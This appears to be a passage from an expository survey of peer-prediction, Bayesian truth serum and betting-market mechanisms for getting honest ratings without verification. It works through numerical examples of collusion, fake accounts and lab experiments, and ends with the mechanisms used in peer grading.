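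Much of the extra cost in the second row comes from ruling out the plan in which everyone reports the opposite of what she saw. Without that constraint, payments of $7.11 and $5.42 would be enough, and an honest report would cost about $1.37. In the third row, unanimity is still an equilibrium, but it pays slightly less than honesty. The difference can be a fraction of a cent, which is enough for the proof but may be too small to persuade a client to report honestly.

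The 2009 paper proves that payments like those in the second row exist whenever there are at least four raters. However, it considers only plans without randomness, so it does not cover a client who tosses a coin before deciding whether to lie.

### Everyone plays a different part

If clients can coordinate on different strategies for different members, no payments can make honesty the only equilibrium. Suppose that, under the payments in the second row of the table, three clients always say "bad" and the fourth always says "good". The three get $12.37 each and the fourth gets a cent. Any client who switched alone would get nothing, so this is an equilibrium too.

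Jurca and Faltings prove that every scheme has an equilibrium in which each client always gives the same report, whatever her experience. The proof starts with just enough clients saying "good" that each of them is paid more for it than for saying "bad", while the rest say "bad". If one of the rest would gain by switching, she switches, and this repeats until no one else would gain or everyone is saying "good". In either case, no client can gain by changing her report alone.

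However, someone has to accept the badly paid role. The center can make that role less stable by paying the cent for unanimity instead of dissent. The fourth client then prefers to join the others, and all four get a cent each. Jurca and Faltings (2009) prove that with four raters, suitable payments of this kind leave only three equilibria without randomness: honesty, always "good" and always "bad". Honesty pays far more than the other two.

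If the clients can share their pay, the three can compensate the fourth, and everyone makes $9.28. Jurca and Faltings accept that no payment scheme can stop a group that includes every rater and pools its money. A scheme also can't give clients a strict incentive to be honest if they compare notes after the work is done, because once a client knows what the others will report, the same report pays her best whatever she saw.

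### Only some raters collude

A center can do better if some raters are honest regardless of the pay, even if it can't tell which ones. Jurca and Faltings suppose that $k$ of the $N$ raters may collude without sharing their pay and that the rest are honest. They look for payments that make an honest report each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders report.

With four clients, two of whom may collude, the center can pay for a "bad" report $1.58 if all three others say "bad" and $3.58 if exactly one says "good". For a "good" report, it can pay $2.20 if exactly two others say "good" and $0.94 if all three do. After a good job, a colluder whose accomplice says "bad" expects $1.72 from honesty and $0.72 from lying. If her accomplice says "good", she expects $1.14 from honesty and $0.14 from lying. Honesty also pays a dollar more after a bad job, whatever her accomplice says. An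 honest report costs the center about $1.25, ten cents more than under the cheapest scheme.

No payments can withstand collusion by more than half of the raters. A colluder's accomplices then submit at least as many reports as the honest raters, so they can always choose reports that offset the honest ones and make lying profitable.

To see how often that limit can be reached, Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems, each with 2 to 20 types of product. In the 2009 version, they found payments that resisted the largest possible coalition in 99.98% of problems with 5 raters and 96.3% of those with 25. Resisting collusion added almost nothing to the cost of the payments when fewer than a third of the raters colluded. Above a third, the cost rose exponentially, so they treat a third as the practical limit.

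The 2009 paper also claims that the four-rater scheme with a cent for unanimity leaves honesty as the only equilibrium when three clients collude and the fourth is honest. The claim fails in the plumber example. If the three always say "bad", the honest client will disagree with them whenever she gets a good job, which happens 75% of the time. Each colluder then gets $12.37, for an average of $9.28 across all jobs, and would get nothing by saying "good". The honest client is the one paid badly. A center that rewards near-unanimity should therefore guard against coalitions of all the raters but one.

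Ordinary peer prediction also has some resistance to small groups. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) work out how large a group must be for its members to gain by colluding, if they agree on a plan before seeing anything. In one of their examples, 100 raters each see a high or low signal, two thirds of signals are high, and the center scores each rater against all the others with a quadratic rule. A group that always reports "high" needs at least 28 members for them to earn more on average than they would by being honest. If members refuse any plan that would lower their expected pay after a low signal, the group needs at least 45.

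### One person with many accounts

When one person runs several accounts, she cares only about their total revenue. She can accept a lower payment on one account to raise the payments on the others, so it isn't enough to make honesty the best strategy for each account separately. Jurca and Faltings instead require that if $c$ of her $k$ accounts had good experiences, her total expected pay is highest when she reports "good" from exactly $c$ accounts, no matter which ones.

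This weaker requirement lets the center tolerate far more fake accounts than colluders. In theory, one honest outside report is enough. The center treats the person controlling the fake accounts as a single rater who reports how many of her experiences were good. It uses that number to forecast the outside report, scores the forecast with a strictly proper rule, and divides the score among her accounts.

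If Alice controls three of the six accounts reviewing the plumber, the scheme in the 2009 paper pays up to $45.54 for a single report and costs about $5 per report when everyone is honest. If she controls five of the six, a single payment can reach $5,569, and the average payment is nearly $1,800. In both cases, Alice gains at least a dollar in total by being honest. In the simulations, the cost rose exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the accounts.

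The scheme also depends on the center knowing how many accounts she has. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that payments designed for one size of coalition may fail for a smaller one. They believe this will not matter in practice, but their own example suggests that it does. Under the payments for three accounts, a client with only one account does better by lying when the other five reports are honest. After a good job, the client expects $3.72 for an honest report and $7.41 for saying "bad". After a bad job, the client expects $8.65 for an honest report and $22.22 for saying "good". The payments therefore keep Alice honest only if clients with one account report honestly against their own interests.

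The model also assumes that Alice has had a separate experience with the plumber for each of her accounts. This could be true of a company that hired him for several buildings, but not of a restaurant owner who opens thirty accounts without having a separate meal to report on for each.

More recent work still needs some control over identities. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) scores numerical reports, such as sensor readings, against those of other reporters. In an example with eight reporters, any smaller group that shifts its readings by the same amount is penalized. The penalty shrinks as the group grows and disappears if all eight join, so the center still has to prevent one party from controlling all the reporters.

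### What people did when paid this way

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested payments of this kind on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Nearly 2,000 people played 861 games. In the story they read, children receive candy from a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check these claims and paid the players according to them.

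Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each player received $1 plus her average pay per round. The researchers inferred players' strategies with a statistical model, and a simpler count gave almost the same results.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Actual average pay | Games that settled on honesty | Games that settled on fixed claims |
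|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players; matching on M&M's pays $1.50, on gummy bears $1.20 | $0.91 | $1.13 | About 5% or fewer | About 46% on M&M's |
| Three players; any match pays $1.50 | $0.98 | $1.05 | Under 4% | 36% on gummy bears |
| Four players; unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.87 | None | Under 5% |
| Four players; unanimity pays only $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.57 | None | Under 2% |

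Consistent with the theory, many three-player groups, even without talking, found a fixed claim that paid better than honesty. When both kinds of match paid the same, they usually chose gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some players later gave this as their reason.

The four-player rules pay the most for agreeing with two of the other three players, an idea from Jurca and Faltings. These rules discouraged unanimity, but no group settled on honesty. Under the first rule, 20% of players were honest throughout, and under the second, 16% were. Many of the rest seemed to be choosing at random or still experimenting.

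Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them were honest throughout, although honesty earned them nothing extra. The researchers concluded that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than lying, because the payments prompt people to look for a better strategy.

That conclusion may not apply to every rating system. Reporting a candy takes no effort, but reviewing a paper does, and a flat fee gives a referee no reason to read the paper. The players on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, so pay was not the only difference between them and the other players. Lehmann adds that playing repeatedly with the same people made it easy to learn to coordinate, which a real center could prevent. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest shuffling the groups after every round.

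The stakes were also small. Under the last rule, a player with a gummy bear who expected the others to be honest could earn about 39 cents by reporting it and 37 cents by claiming M&M's. Since her bonus was an average over 30 rounds, one such lie cost her less than a tenth of a cent. By the end, 26% of players always claimed M&M's. These results are good evidence that making honesty an equilibrium is not enough to make people honest, though they tell us little about how people would respond to a large reward for honesty.

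### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong, Schoenebeck and Katrina Ligett object that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium. A real center would tell its raters this, and could also set the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than every other. The researchers call such an equilibrium focal.

They first counted the equilibria that a center has to beat, including those with random strategies, which Jurca and Faltings left out. With two possible signals, the original peer-prediction method has between seven and nine equilibria. In one of their examples, a restaurant satisfies each customer with a fixed probability between 40% and 80%, with every value equally likely. Under a quadratic rule, honest customers score about 0.52 on average. If they all say "satisfied", they score 0.715, and if they all say "dissatisfied", 0.358. (The paper gives a payment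 of 1 for both unanimous equilibria, but these figures come from its payment table.) In other equilibria, customers sometimes lie. In one, dissatisfied customers always report honestly, and satisfied customers do so 95.5% of the time.

Kong and Schoenebeck deal with the equilibria in two steps:

1. They choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium in which reports still depend on what raters saw. For some priors, the best rule is very simple. Two raters who disagree get nothing, and matching on one signal pays more than matching on the other.
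2. They fine each rater if all the *other* raters give the same report. She can't affect whether she is fined, so her reasons for choosing one report over another stay the same. But if everyone agrees to say "satisfied", everyone pays the fine.

Honest raters who happen to be unanimous also pay the fine, so the method needs a group large enough to make this rare. Suppose a restaurant satisfies between 50% and 90% of its customers, again with every value equally likely. Ten honest customers would all be satisfied about 7% of the time, and twenty-nine about 0.4% of the time. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the method needs at most 30 raters for this prior. Making honesty focal is impossible with only two raters.

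The center also has to know the prior, and one signal must be more common than the other. If both are equally common, raters who all report the opposite of what they saw earn as much as honest ones.

The guarantee covers only equilibria, in which no rater gains by changing her report alone. A group that shares its pay can avoid the fine by having two members say "dissatisfied" while everyone else says "satisfied". For each member, the others' reports then include at least one "dissatisfied", so nobody is fined, and in a large group nearly all pairs of reports still match. The two dissenters would rather switch to "satisfied", but the rest can pay them not to.

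A stronger guarantee would make honesty pay more than any plan the raters could agree on, even one that is not an equilibrium. According to Han, Tao and colleagues, no known mechanism achieves this when raters judge a single item, but some do when each rater judges many items.

Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, calls the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". He thinks this is partly because most mechanisms are too complicated to explain to the people being paid. The experiment did not test Kong and Schoenebeck's advice to tell raters about the honest equilibrium, so it is unclear whether players who ignored that equilibrium would choose it if told about it.

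## Asking raters to predict, or bet on, other people's answers

To pay raters by peer prediction, the center has to know what they believed before they saw the item. If it doesn't know this, it can ask raters to predict other people's answers or let them bet on those answers.

Both methods rely on people treating their own answer as evidence about everyone else's. In 1977, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would wear a "Repent" sign around campus. Students who were willing guessed that more of the others would agree than unwilling students did. Psychologists called this a "false consensus", but Robyn Dawes later argued that it is reasonable, because a person who knows only her own preference can use it as a sample of one to estimate what others prefer.

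Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, show how a center can use this, taking the example of a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. They also know that the others' lower estimates will pull down the average, so they should expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, people who have never exaggerated should expect "no" to be more common than predicted. If the center pays for answers that are surprisingly common, everyone expects to earn the most by answering truthfully, even people who think they are in the minority.

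### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec turned this idea into a payment rule, the Bayesian truth serum, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). The center asks each rater two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the other raters will give each possible answer? Let $\bar x_k$ be the share who give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it. A rater who answers $k$ and predicts the shares $y_1, y_2, \dots$ scores

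$$\underbrace{\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}}+\;\alpha\underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}.$$

The information score is positive if her answer is more common than predicted. The prediction score is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The weight $\alpha$, which must be positive, sets how much the prediction score counts.

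Take the restaurant from the peer-prediction example, where a diner predicts that 71% of diners will say "good" if her own meal was good, and 54% if it was bad. If many diners answer honestly, the information scores are:

| Quality | Share saying "good" | Average prediction for "good" | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 68% | +0.22 | −0.73 |
| Low | 45% | 61% | −0.30 | +0.38 |

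After a bad meal, a diner thinks there is a 21% chance that the restaurant is high quality. She expects an information score of +0.15 if she says "bad" and −0.19 if she says "good", although she still thinks most diners will say "good". After a good meal, she expects +0.04 if she says "good" and −0.34 if she says "bad". The center can pay these scores without knowing the prior or how often each kind of restaurant serves a good meal.

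This works because the information score is a forecast's score in disguise. Suppose everyone else is honest, and the sample is so large that $\bar x_k$ equals the true share $\omega_k$. Write $\omega$ for the full set of shares. If another rater saw the signal $s$, her honest prediction for answer $k$ is $\Pr(k\mid s)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\omega_k}{\Pr(k\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(\omega\mid k,s)}{\Pr(\omega\mid s)}.$$

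The information score is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the other raters. The numerator on the right-hand side is the probability that someone who had seen both $k$ and $s$ would give to the true shares. The denominator does not depend on the first rater's answer. So when she chooses an answer, she chooses a forecast of the true shares, and the center scores it with the logarithmic rule. She gets the best forecast by reporting the signal she saw.

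### Who pays, and who can cheat

Adding up the scores of all $n$ raters gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,n\sum_k \bar x_k\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}.$$

The sum over $k$ is never negative, so the center pays out money if $\alpha$ is below 1 and collects money if it is above 1. At $\alpha=1$ the scores sum to zero whatever the raters report. For example, if 85 of 100 diners had a good meal, each of those 85 gains about 0.17 and each of the other 15 loses about 0.95.

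As with other balanced budgets, raters then have no financial reason to join. Worse, the incentive to join can depend on what they saw. At $\alpha=1$, a diner who had a good meal expects to lose about 0.05 in total, while one who had a bad meal expects to gain about 0.09. Unless the center also pays raters for taking part, diners who had a good meal may not submit ratings.

If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero, which is also the average score for honesty at $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, a group whose members trust each other can do much better by all saying "good" while predicting that only 1% will. At $\alpha=0.5$, they each score about 2.3, compared with about 0.04 for honest diners. Each member would score still higher by secretly predicting 100%, so the plan works only if the agreement is enforceable or one person controls all the accounts.

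Fake accounts can also be effective when mixed with honest raters. Suppose 100 honest diners review a low-quality restaurant, and the owner adds 30 accounts that say "good" and correctly predict the resulting share of "good" answers. He raises that share from 45% to 58% and loses only about 0.04 per account. With 41 or more accounts, "good" becomes more common than predicted, and the fake accounts start to earn money.

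### What the truth serum assumes

The proof assumes that all raters have the same prior, that raters with the same signal make the same prediction, and that the sample is so large that no single answer changes the shares. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, since people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions. Lehmann notes that a center could check its own data for such differences, but found no study that reported doing so.

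The formula also doesn't account for any order among the answers. Lehmann describes a survey that asked energy experts to choose among ranges for future price changes. For oil in Australia, experts who forecast a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50% would have scored well, while those who chose 26–50% would have scored below zero. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the assumptions failed, and the scores would be hard to explain to an expert who chose the middle range.

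Predicting everyone's answers is also extra work. Weaver and Prelec suggest asking only a small random group for predictions and using those predictions to score everyone else's answers.

Witkowski and Parkes solved the problem of small samples for questions with two answers with their robust Bayesian truth serum, which works with three raters. To score Ann's answer, the center takes Bob's prediction, moves it up if Ann says "good" and down if she says "bad", and scores the result against Carol's answer with the quadratic rule. Suppose Bob had a good meal and predicts a 71% chance of "good". If Ann knew this, she would put the chance that Carol says "good" at 76% after a good meal of her own and 59% after a bad one. If Bob had a bad meal and predicts 54%, Ann's figures would be 59% and 48%. Each time, her honest answer moves Bob's prediction in the direction of her own estimate, so she doesn't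 need to know what he predicted.

### Asking before and after the experience

Ann's reasoning about Bob still depends on their sharing a prior. Witkowski and Parkes remove this assumption by comparing each rater only with herself:

1. Before the experience, the rater states the probability $y$ that another rater will have a good one.
2. After it, she states a new probability $y'$.
3. The center records "good" if $y'$ is higher than $y$ and "bad" if it is lower.
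4. It scores both probabilities against the answer it recorded for another rater, using a strictly proper rule, and pays her the sum.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition of a proper rule. A good experience always raises her estimate and a bad one always lowers it, so if the other rater is honest, the center records that rater's signal correctly. Her own reports can't change that record, so she does best by stating her true belief each time. She doesn't need an opinion about what the other rater believed beforehand.

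In their camera example, a disappointed buyer lowers her estimate of another buyer's chance of being satisfied from 59% to 34%. Under the quadratic rule, she earns 1.54 if the other buyer is also disappointed and 1.40 if he is satisfied. (The paper gives 1.54 for a satisfied buyer, but its formula gives that figure for a disappointed one.)

Since many people would rather give a rating than a second probability, Witkowski and Parkes also offer a version in which the buyer only says whether she was satisfied. The center then moves her first probability up or down by a fixed amount $\delta$, depending on her answer, and scores the result. This alone would give her a reason to report a first probability closer to 50%, $p(1-\delta)+\delta/2$ instead of $p$, so the center makes that adjustment for her and she can state $p$ honestly. The center has to keep $\delta$ small enough, which requires knowing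 roughly how much one experience changes people's minds.

Both versions handle only two possible signals, and both require the center to reach raters before the experience. A hotel site can do this when a guest books, but a review site usually has no contact with diners until after they have eaten. Neither version prevents collusion. If all the camera buyers say 99% beforehand and 100% afterwards, the center records that everyone was satisfied and pays each of them almost 2, compared with an average of about 1.56 for honest reports.

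### When some raters have seen more than others

So far, we have assumed that each rater has had one experience. But a regular customer knows more about a restaurant than someone who went once, so a center should give the regular's opinion more weight. In *Collective Revelation*, Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009) find out how much each person knows by asking how easily she would change her mind.

Suppose everyone starts out thinking that the share of good meals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The center asks each of three diners to estimate the share, and then to say what they would estimate after hearing about four more meals, all good.

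| Diner | Meals eaten | Estimate | Estimate after four more good meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 bad | 33% | 71% |
| Bob | 7 good, 1 bad | 80% | 86% |
| Carol | 1 good, 1 bad | 50% | 75% |

Ann's estimate moves a long way because she has seen so little. From each pair of numbers, the center can work out exactly how many good and bad meals a diner has had. It adds up the meals and estimates the share at 69%, as if the three had pooled their experiences. A simple average of their estimates would be 54%.

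The center pays each diner according to how well her implied beliefs predict the meals it has inferred for the others. It has to score her against at least two meals, because scoring her against only one can reveal her estimate but not how sure she is of it. To get this extra information, Goel and colleagues go back to assuming that the center knows the common prior. They also assume that the diners' experiences are independent. If Ann and Bob shared the same bad fish, the center would wrongly treat their reports as two independent pieces of evidence.

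Their method of balancing the budget applies more widely. As in the original peer-prediction method, nobody may fund a score that her own report can affect. Goel and colleagues therefore place the raters in a circle and compute the score $S_i$ of rater $i$ from a group of $k$ raters, consisting of $i$ and the next $k-1$. Her net payment is

$$S_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}S_{i+j}.$$

With five raters and groups of three, Ann receives her own score minus the average of Bob's and Carol's. The center computes Bob's score from the reports of Bob, Carol and Dan, and Carol's from those of Carol, Dan and Eve, so Ann can't affect either score and her incentives stay the same. The payments to all five raters sum to zero.

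This works whenever $k$ is less than $n/2+1$ and the mechanism can run on a group of size $k$. Goel and colleagues also apply it to the truth serum, but the truth serum needs large groups, so this would require about twice as many raters. The center can also add a fixed subsidy to give people a reason to join.

### Betting on the share of "yes" answers

Many people find it hard to state a probability, but most can decide whether to take a bet. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) has raters trade an asset whose value is the share of people who answer "yes" to a question. If 60% say "yes", an asset worth at most $1 pays 60 cents.

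Each rater first answers "yes" or "no". The center then draws a price at random between $0 and $1. Raters who said "yes" may buy the asset at that price, and those who said "no" may sell it. All trades are with the center. It sells to "yes" raters only if most "no" raters are willing to sell, and buys from "no" raters only if most "yes" raters are willing to buy.

Let $\omega_1$ be the share of "yes" answers that someone expects if her own true answer is "yes", and $\omega_0$ the share expected by someone whose true answer is "no". If the question is whether the meal was good, these are 71% and 54%. When everyone is honest, buyers accept any price below $\omega_1$ and sellers any price above $\omega_0$, so trade takes place only between 54 and 71 cents. A diner who had a good meal and says so can expect to earn

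$$\int_{\omega_0}^{\omega_1}(\omega_1-p)\,dp=\frac{(\omega_1-\omega_0)^2}{2}\approx 0.015.$$

If she says "no" instead, she can only sell. She thinks the asset is worth 71 cents, so she wants to sell only above that price. No honest buyer will trade at those prices, so the center won't either, and lying earns her nothing at best. The same argument applies in reverse to a diner who had a bad meal, and she expects the same profit from honesty.

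The center makes up the difference when there are more buyers than sellers, or the reverse. If $n$ raters trade at price $p$ and the share of "yes" turns out to be $\omega$, the center pays

$$n(2\omega-1)(\omega-p).$$

Suppose 85 of 100 diners say "yes" and the price is 60 cents. The 85 buyers gain 25 cents each, the 15 sellers lose 25 cents each, and the center pays the difference of $17.50. The center breaks even if the two sides are the same size, and makes money if the larger side loses. It can lose at most $1 per rater and make at most 12.5 cents per rater. Honest raters all expect to gain, so on average the center must lose money.

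The center also keeps the two sides from learning from each other. If Ann could trade directly with Bob, his willingness to sell would reveal that he had a bad meal. Once each knew how the other's meal had been, they would expect the same share and have no reason to bet. For the same reason, everyone has to trade at the same time.

In small groups, a rater could change the asset's value with her own answer. Baillon therefore has each rater bet on the answers of three others, and cancels her trade if those three agree. The method needs at least four raters.

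Unlike in the truth serum, the center does not ask anyone for a prediction, and a rater can work out her own payment. But a market has only two sides, so it suits only yes-or-no questions. For a question with $k$ answers, Baillon suggests dividing a large sample into $k-1$ groups and asking each group about a different answer.

Raters gain nothing by all saying "yes", because nobody trades without a seller, but they can profit if one of them says "no". If 99 of 100 raters say "yes" and the last agrees to sell at any price below 99 cents, the 99 buyers make more than enough to cover her loss. The group takes about $48 from the center on average over the random price, compared with about $1.55 for honest diners. One person with 100 accounts could do the same without sharing the profit.

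### A fixed price, for raters who have to make an effort

In Baillon's market, most random prices lead to no trade. In the restaurant example, trade happens only about 18% of the time, so raters have little reason to go and eat there. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) instead sets the price at the share of "yes" answers that people expect beforehand. Each rater decides whether to pay the cost of getting a signal, answers "yes" or "no", and then buys or sells one unit.

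For the restaurant, the price would be 65 cents. A diner who hasn't eaten thinks the asset is worth exactly that, so she expects to make nothing by buying or selling. A good meal raises her estimate to 71 cents and a bad one lowers it to 54, so eating first lets her make an average of 8 cents by trading. The asset would need a top value of $12.50 to cover the $1 of effort in the earlier example. With a random price, it would need a top value of about $112, partly because a diner who hasn't eaten can also make money by saying "yes" and buying whenever the price is low.

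With a fixed price, the center again needs to know something about the prior, but only one number. Honest diners will still take the right side at any price between 54 and 71 cents, but at any price other than 65 cents, people who haven't eaten can also bet profitably. The center also has to keep Baillon's rule that nobody trades unless there are both buyers and sellers. Otherwise everyone could say "yes" and pay 65 cents for an asset that is then worth a dollar.

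Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, avoid assuming a common prior by having raters bet on how an item compares with another chosen at random. Raters only have to agree that two people's signals are more closely related when both have seen the same item. Honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others.

Bets can also help the center decide which answer to believe. In *Follow the money, not the majority*, Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025) use the profits of buyers and sellers to judge which side to trust. If the price is 65 cents and 60% say "yes", the sellers make money, which is evidence for "no" despite the majority.

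### Do people respond to the rule, or to being told that honesty pays?

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so the researchers could measure false claims. They told people that a "truth score", invented by an MIT professor and published in *Science*, rewarded honesty, but they did not explain the formula. Some people also earned a bonus for every item they claimed to recognize.

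In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. The top third by truth score won $25 each, while winners in the comparison groups were chosen by lot. In the second experiment, 117 students judged 60 items and saw their earnings after each one. The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to recognize.

| | No truth score | No truth score, bonus for claims | Truth score | Truth score, bonus for claims |
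|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth score almost eliminated the effect of the bonus, and people recognized real items about as often as they did with neither incentive. In another experiment, with 70 people and a bonus for everyone, those paid by truth score claimed to recognize 21% of the invented items, compared with 52% for those who had instead signed an oath to tell the truth.

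Lehmann argues that most of this is evidence for what he calls the "intimidation method", telling people that honesty will earn them the most without explaining the rule. If people believe the statement, it makes no difference what the center does with their answers. The statement can also be false among people who exaggerate, as Weaver and Prelec's own data illustrate. When they calculated truth scores for the people in the first experiment who had earned only the bonus, claiming to recognize an invented item scored +0.23 and denying it scored +0.08.

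Their experiment on donations also fits Lehmann's explanation. They asked 114 people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds the arts. In a binding vote, 44% were in favor, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. Among people who cast a hypothetical vote but were paid by truth score, 47% were in favor, or 50% if they had practiced with the scores first. But in the group without practice, a vote in favor scored +0.35 and a vote against −0.10. People moved toward the answer that paid less, so the promise probably influenced them more than the payments did.

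Other studies that Lehmann reviews also found that the promise has an effect, though often a smaller one:

- Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on donations. Support was 40% when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical with the promise. Warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked equally well.
- Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people online to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. The promise reduced false reports, but showing people their scores as they went along added little.
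- John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had used any of ten questionable research practices. Because the survey was anonymous, the money went to charity. Psychologists who had heard that the truth serum rewards honesty admitted to slightly more.

The psychologists also had to estimate how many of their colleagues who had used each practice would admit it. Lehmann objects that this question assumes some people will lie, while the truth serum rewards honesty only if everyone else is honest. More admissions may well mean more honesty, since few people would falsely confess to bad research, but the increase can't be attributed to the scoring rule.

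The best evidence that the rule itself matters comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec made no promise and did not ask for honesty. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, and showed them the payments after each item. The participants claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items overall, but the rate fell during the survey. In the last quarter, it was significantly lower than in the second experiment's group without truth scores, and at least as low as in the group that had heard the promise.

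People can evidently learn from payments that reward honesty. But the researchers fixed these payments in advance, using scores from the second experiment, so participants were not playing against one another. If others had been learning at the same time, the payments might have rewarded something other than honesty.

Bets are easier to test because the experimenter can explain them fully. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee report two experiments on their market. According to Lehmann, participants in the first had to say which of two equally likely boxes of blue and yellow marbles was the real one. They could draw a marble from the real box as a clue if they did an extra unpaid task. One group earned a flat fee, another bet on other participants' answers, and a third bet on the correct box. The experimenters explained exactly how the payments worked but did not hint that honesty was the best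 strategy.

People who bet on others' answers did significantly more of the extra tasks than those on a flat fee, though fewer than those who bet on the correct box. Lehmann inferred from the results that the extra effort made people's answers more accurate. The second experiment showed that the market can be run in a natural setting. The marble experiment supports the claim that bets on other people's answers can pay for effort, but it did not test whether they still work when a bribe or a friendship gives someone a reason to name the wrong box.

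## Comparing raters across many items, as in peer grading

A center asks raters for predictions, or lets them bet, to learn how much agreement to expect before anyone sees the item. If each rater judges several similar items, the center can estimate this from her other ratings, without asking her anything extra.

Peer grading is the standard example. A large online course can have thousands of essays and nobody to grade them, so each student grades several classmates' essays. The students are the raters, the course is the center, and a student's signal is the grade she thinks an essay deserves after reading it. The course can reward her with money or points toward her own grade.

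### Subtracting agreement that takes no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reward two students for agreeing about the same essay and penalize them if their grades for different essays match. Suppose Ann and Bob both grade essay 1, while only Ann grades essay 2 and only Bob grades essay 3. Ann's score for essay 1 is

$$\mathbf 1[a_1=b_1]-\mathbf 1[a_2=b_3],$$

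where $a$ and $b$ are their grades, and each term is 1 if the two grades match and 0 if they don't. Essays 2 and 3 have nothing to do with each other, so the second term estimates how often the two students would agree without reading.

In an example with numbers from Shnayder and colleagues, Ann and Bob both think an essay deserves an A 40% of the time, and both think it deserves a B 30% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, equally often in each direction, so each thinks that 55% of essays deserve an A. If Bob is honest, Ann can expect the following:

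| What Ann does | Agreement on the same essay | Matches on different essays | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and grades honestly | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| Always gives an A | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads and swaps A and B | 30% | 49.5% | −0.195 |

If both students always give an A, they agree about every essay, but their grades for different essays also match, so they still score zero. So a student who doesn't read the essays expects to score zero. If she will read an essay only when she expects to gain more than one point by it, the instructor can make reading worthwhile by multiplying the scores by a little more than five.

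Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and grading honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any student more. In their model, an essay is either good or bad. A student who doesn't read it can only guess. If Ann is right with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, and a share $h$ of essays is good, Ann's expected score is

$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h(1-h).$$

(The paper's closed formula omits the factor of 2.) Her score rises with her accuracy but shrinks when most essays are similar in quality. If both students are right 80% of the time, she earns 0.18 for honest grading when half the essays are good and only 0.034 when 95% are. A course in which nearly everyone writes well would have to multiply its payments by about five to get the same effort.

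The rule also requires that the essays look alike before anyone reads them and that their qualities be independent of one another. Students must not know which of their essays will count toward the penalty. If Ann knew, she would give those essays a B, because Bob gives that grade less often.

### More than two grades

With more grades, students can gain by lumping some of them together. Suppose Ann and Bob's honest opinions of the same essay are distributed like this:

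| | Bob thinks A | Bob thinks B | Bob thinks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann thinks A | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Ann thinks B | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Ann thinks C | 3% | 6% | 31% |

When two students grade honestly, their grades match 58% of the time on the same essay and 34% of the time on different essays. Their score is the difference, 0.24. If both students give an A whenever they think an essay deserves an A or a B, the match rates rise to 82% and 52%, and the score rises to 0.30.

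The correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues removes this temptation by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of grades $i$ and $j$, it compares how often the pair occurs on the same essay with how often it would occur by chance:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\Pr(i,j)-\Pr(i)\Pr(j).$$

The pair counts as a match if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive. Here, an A from Ann and a B from Bob occur together on 12% of essays, compared with the 9% expected by chance, so they match. Honest students now score 0.30, as much as they could get by lumping the grades together.

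A student's expected score is the sum of the $\Delta_{ij}$ for all the pairs of opinions that lead to matching reports. Honest reporting includes every positive term and no negative one, so no other strategy can do better. If a student gives every essay the same grade, the terms cancel and her expected score is zero.

This is the informed truthfulness defined earlier, which allows ties. In the example, a student gains nothing by distinguishing an A from a B. That problem often disappears on a longer scale. If each grade from 1 to 5 matches itself and its neighbors, a student who reports a 2 as a 1 loses her matches with 3, so she earns strictly more by being honest.

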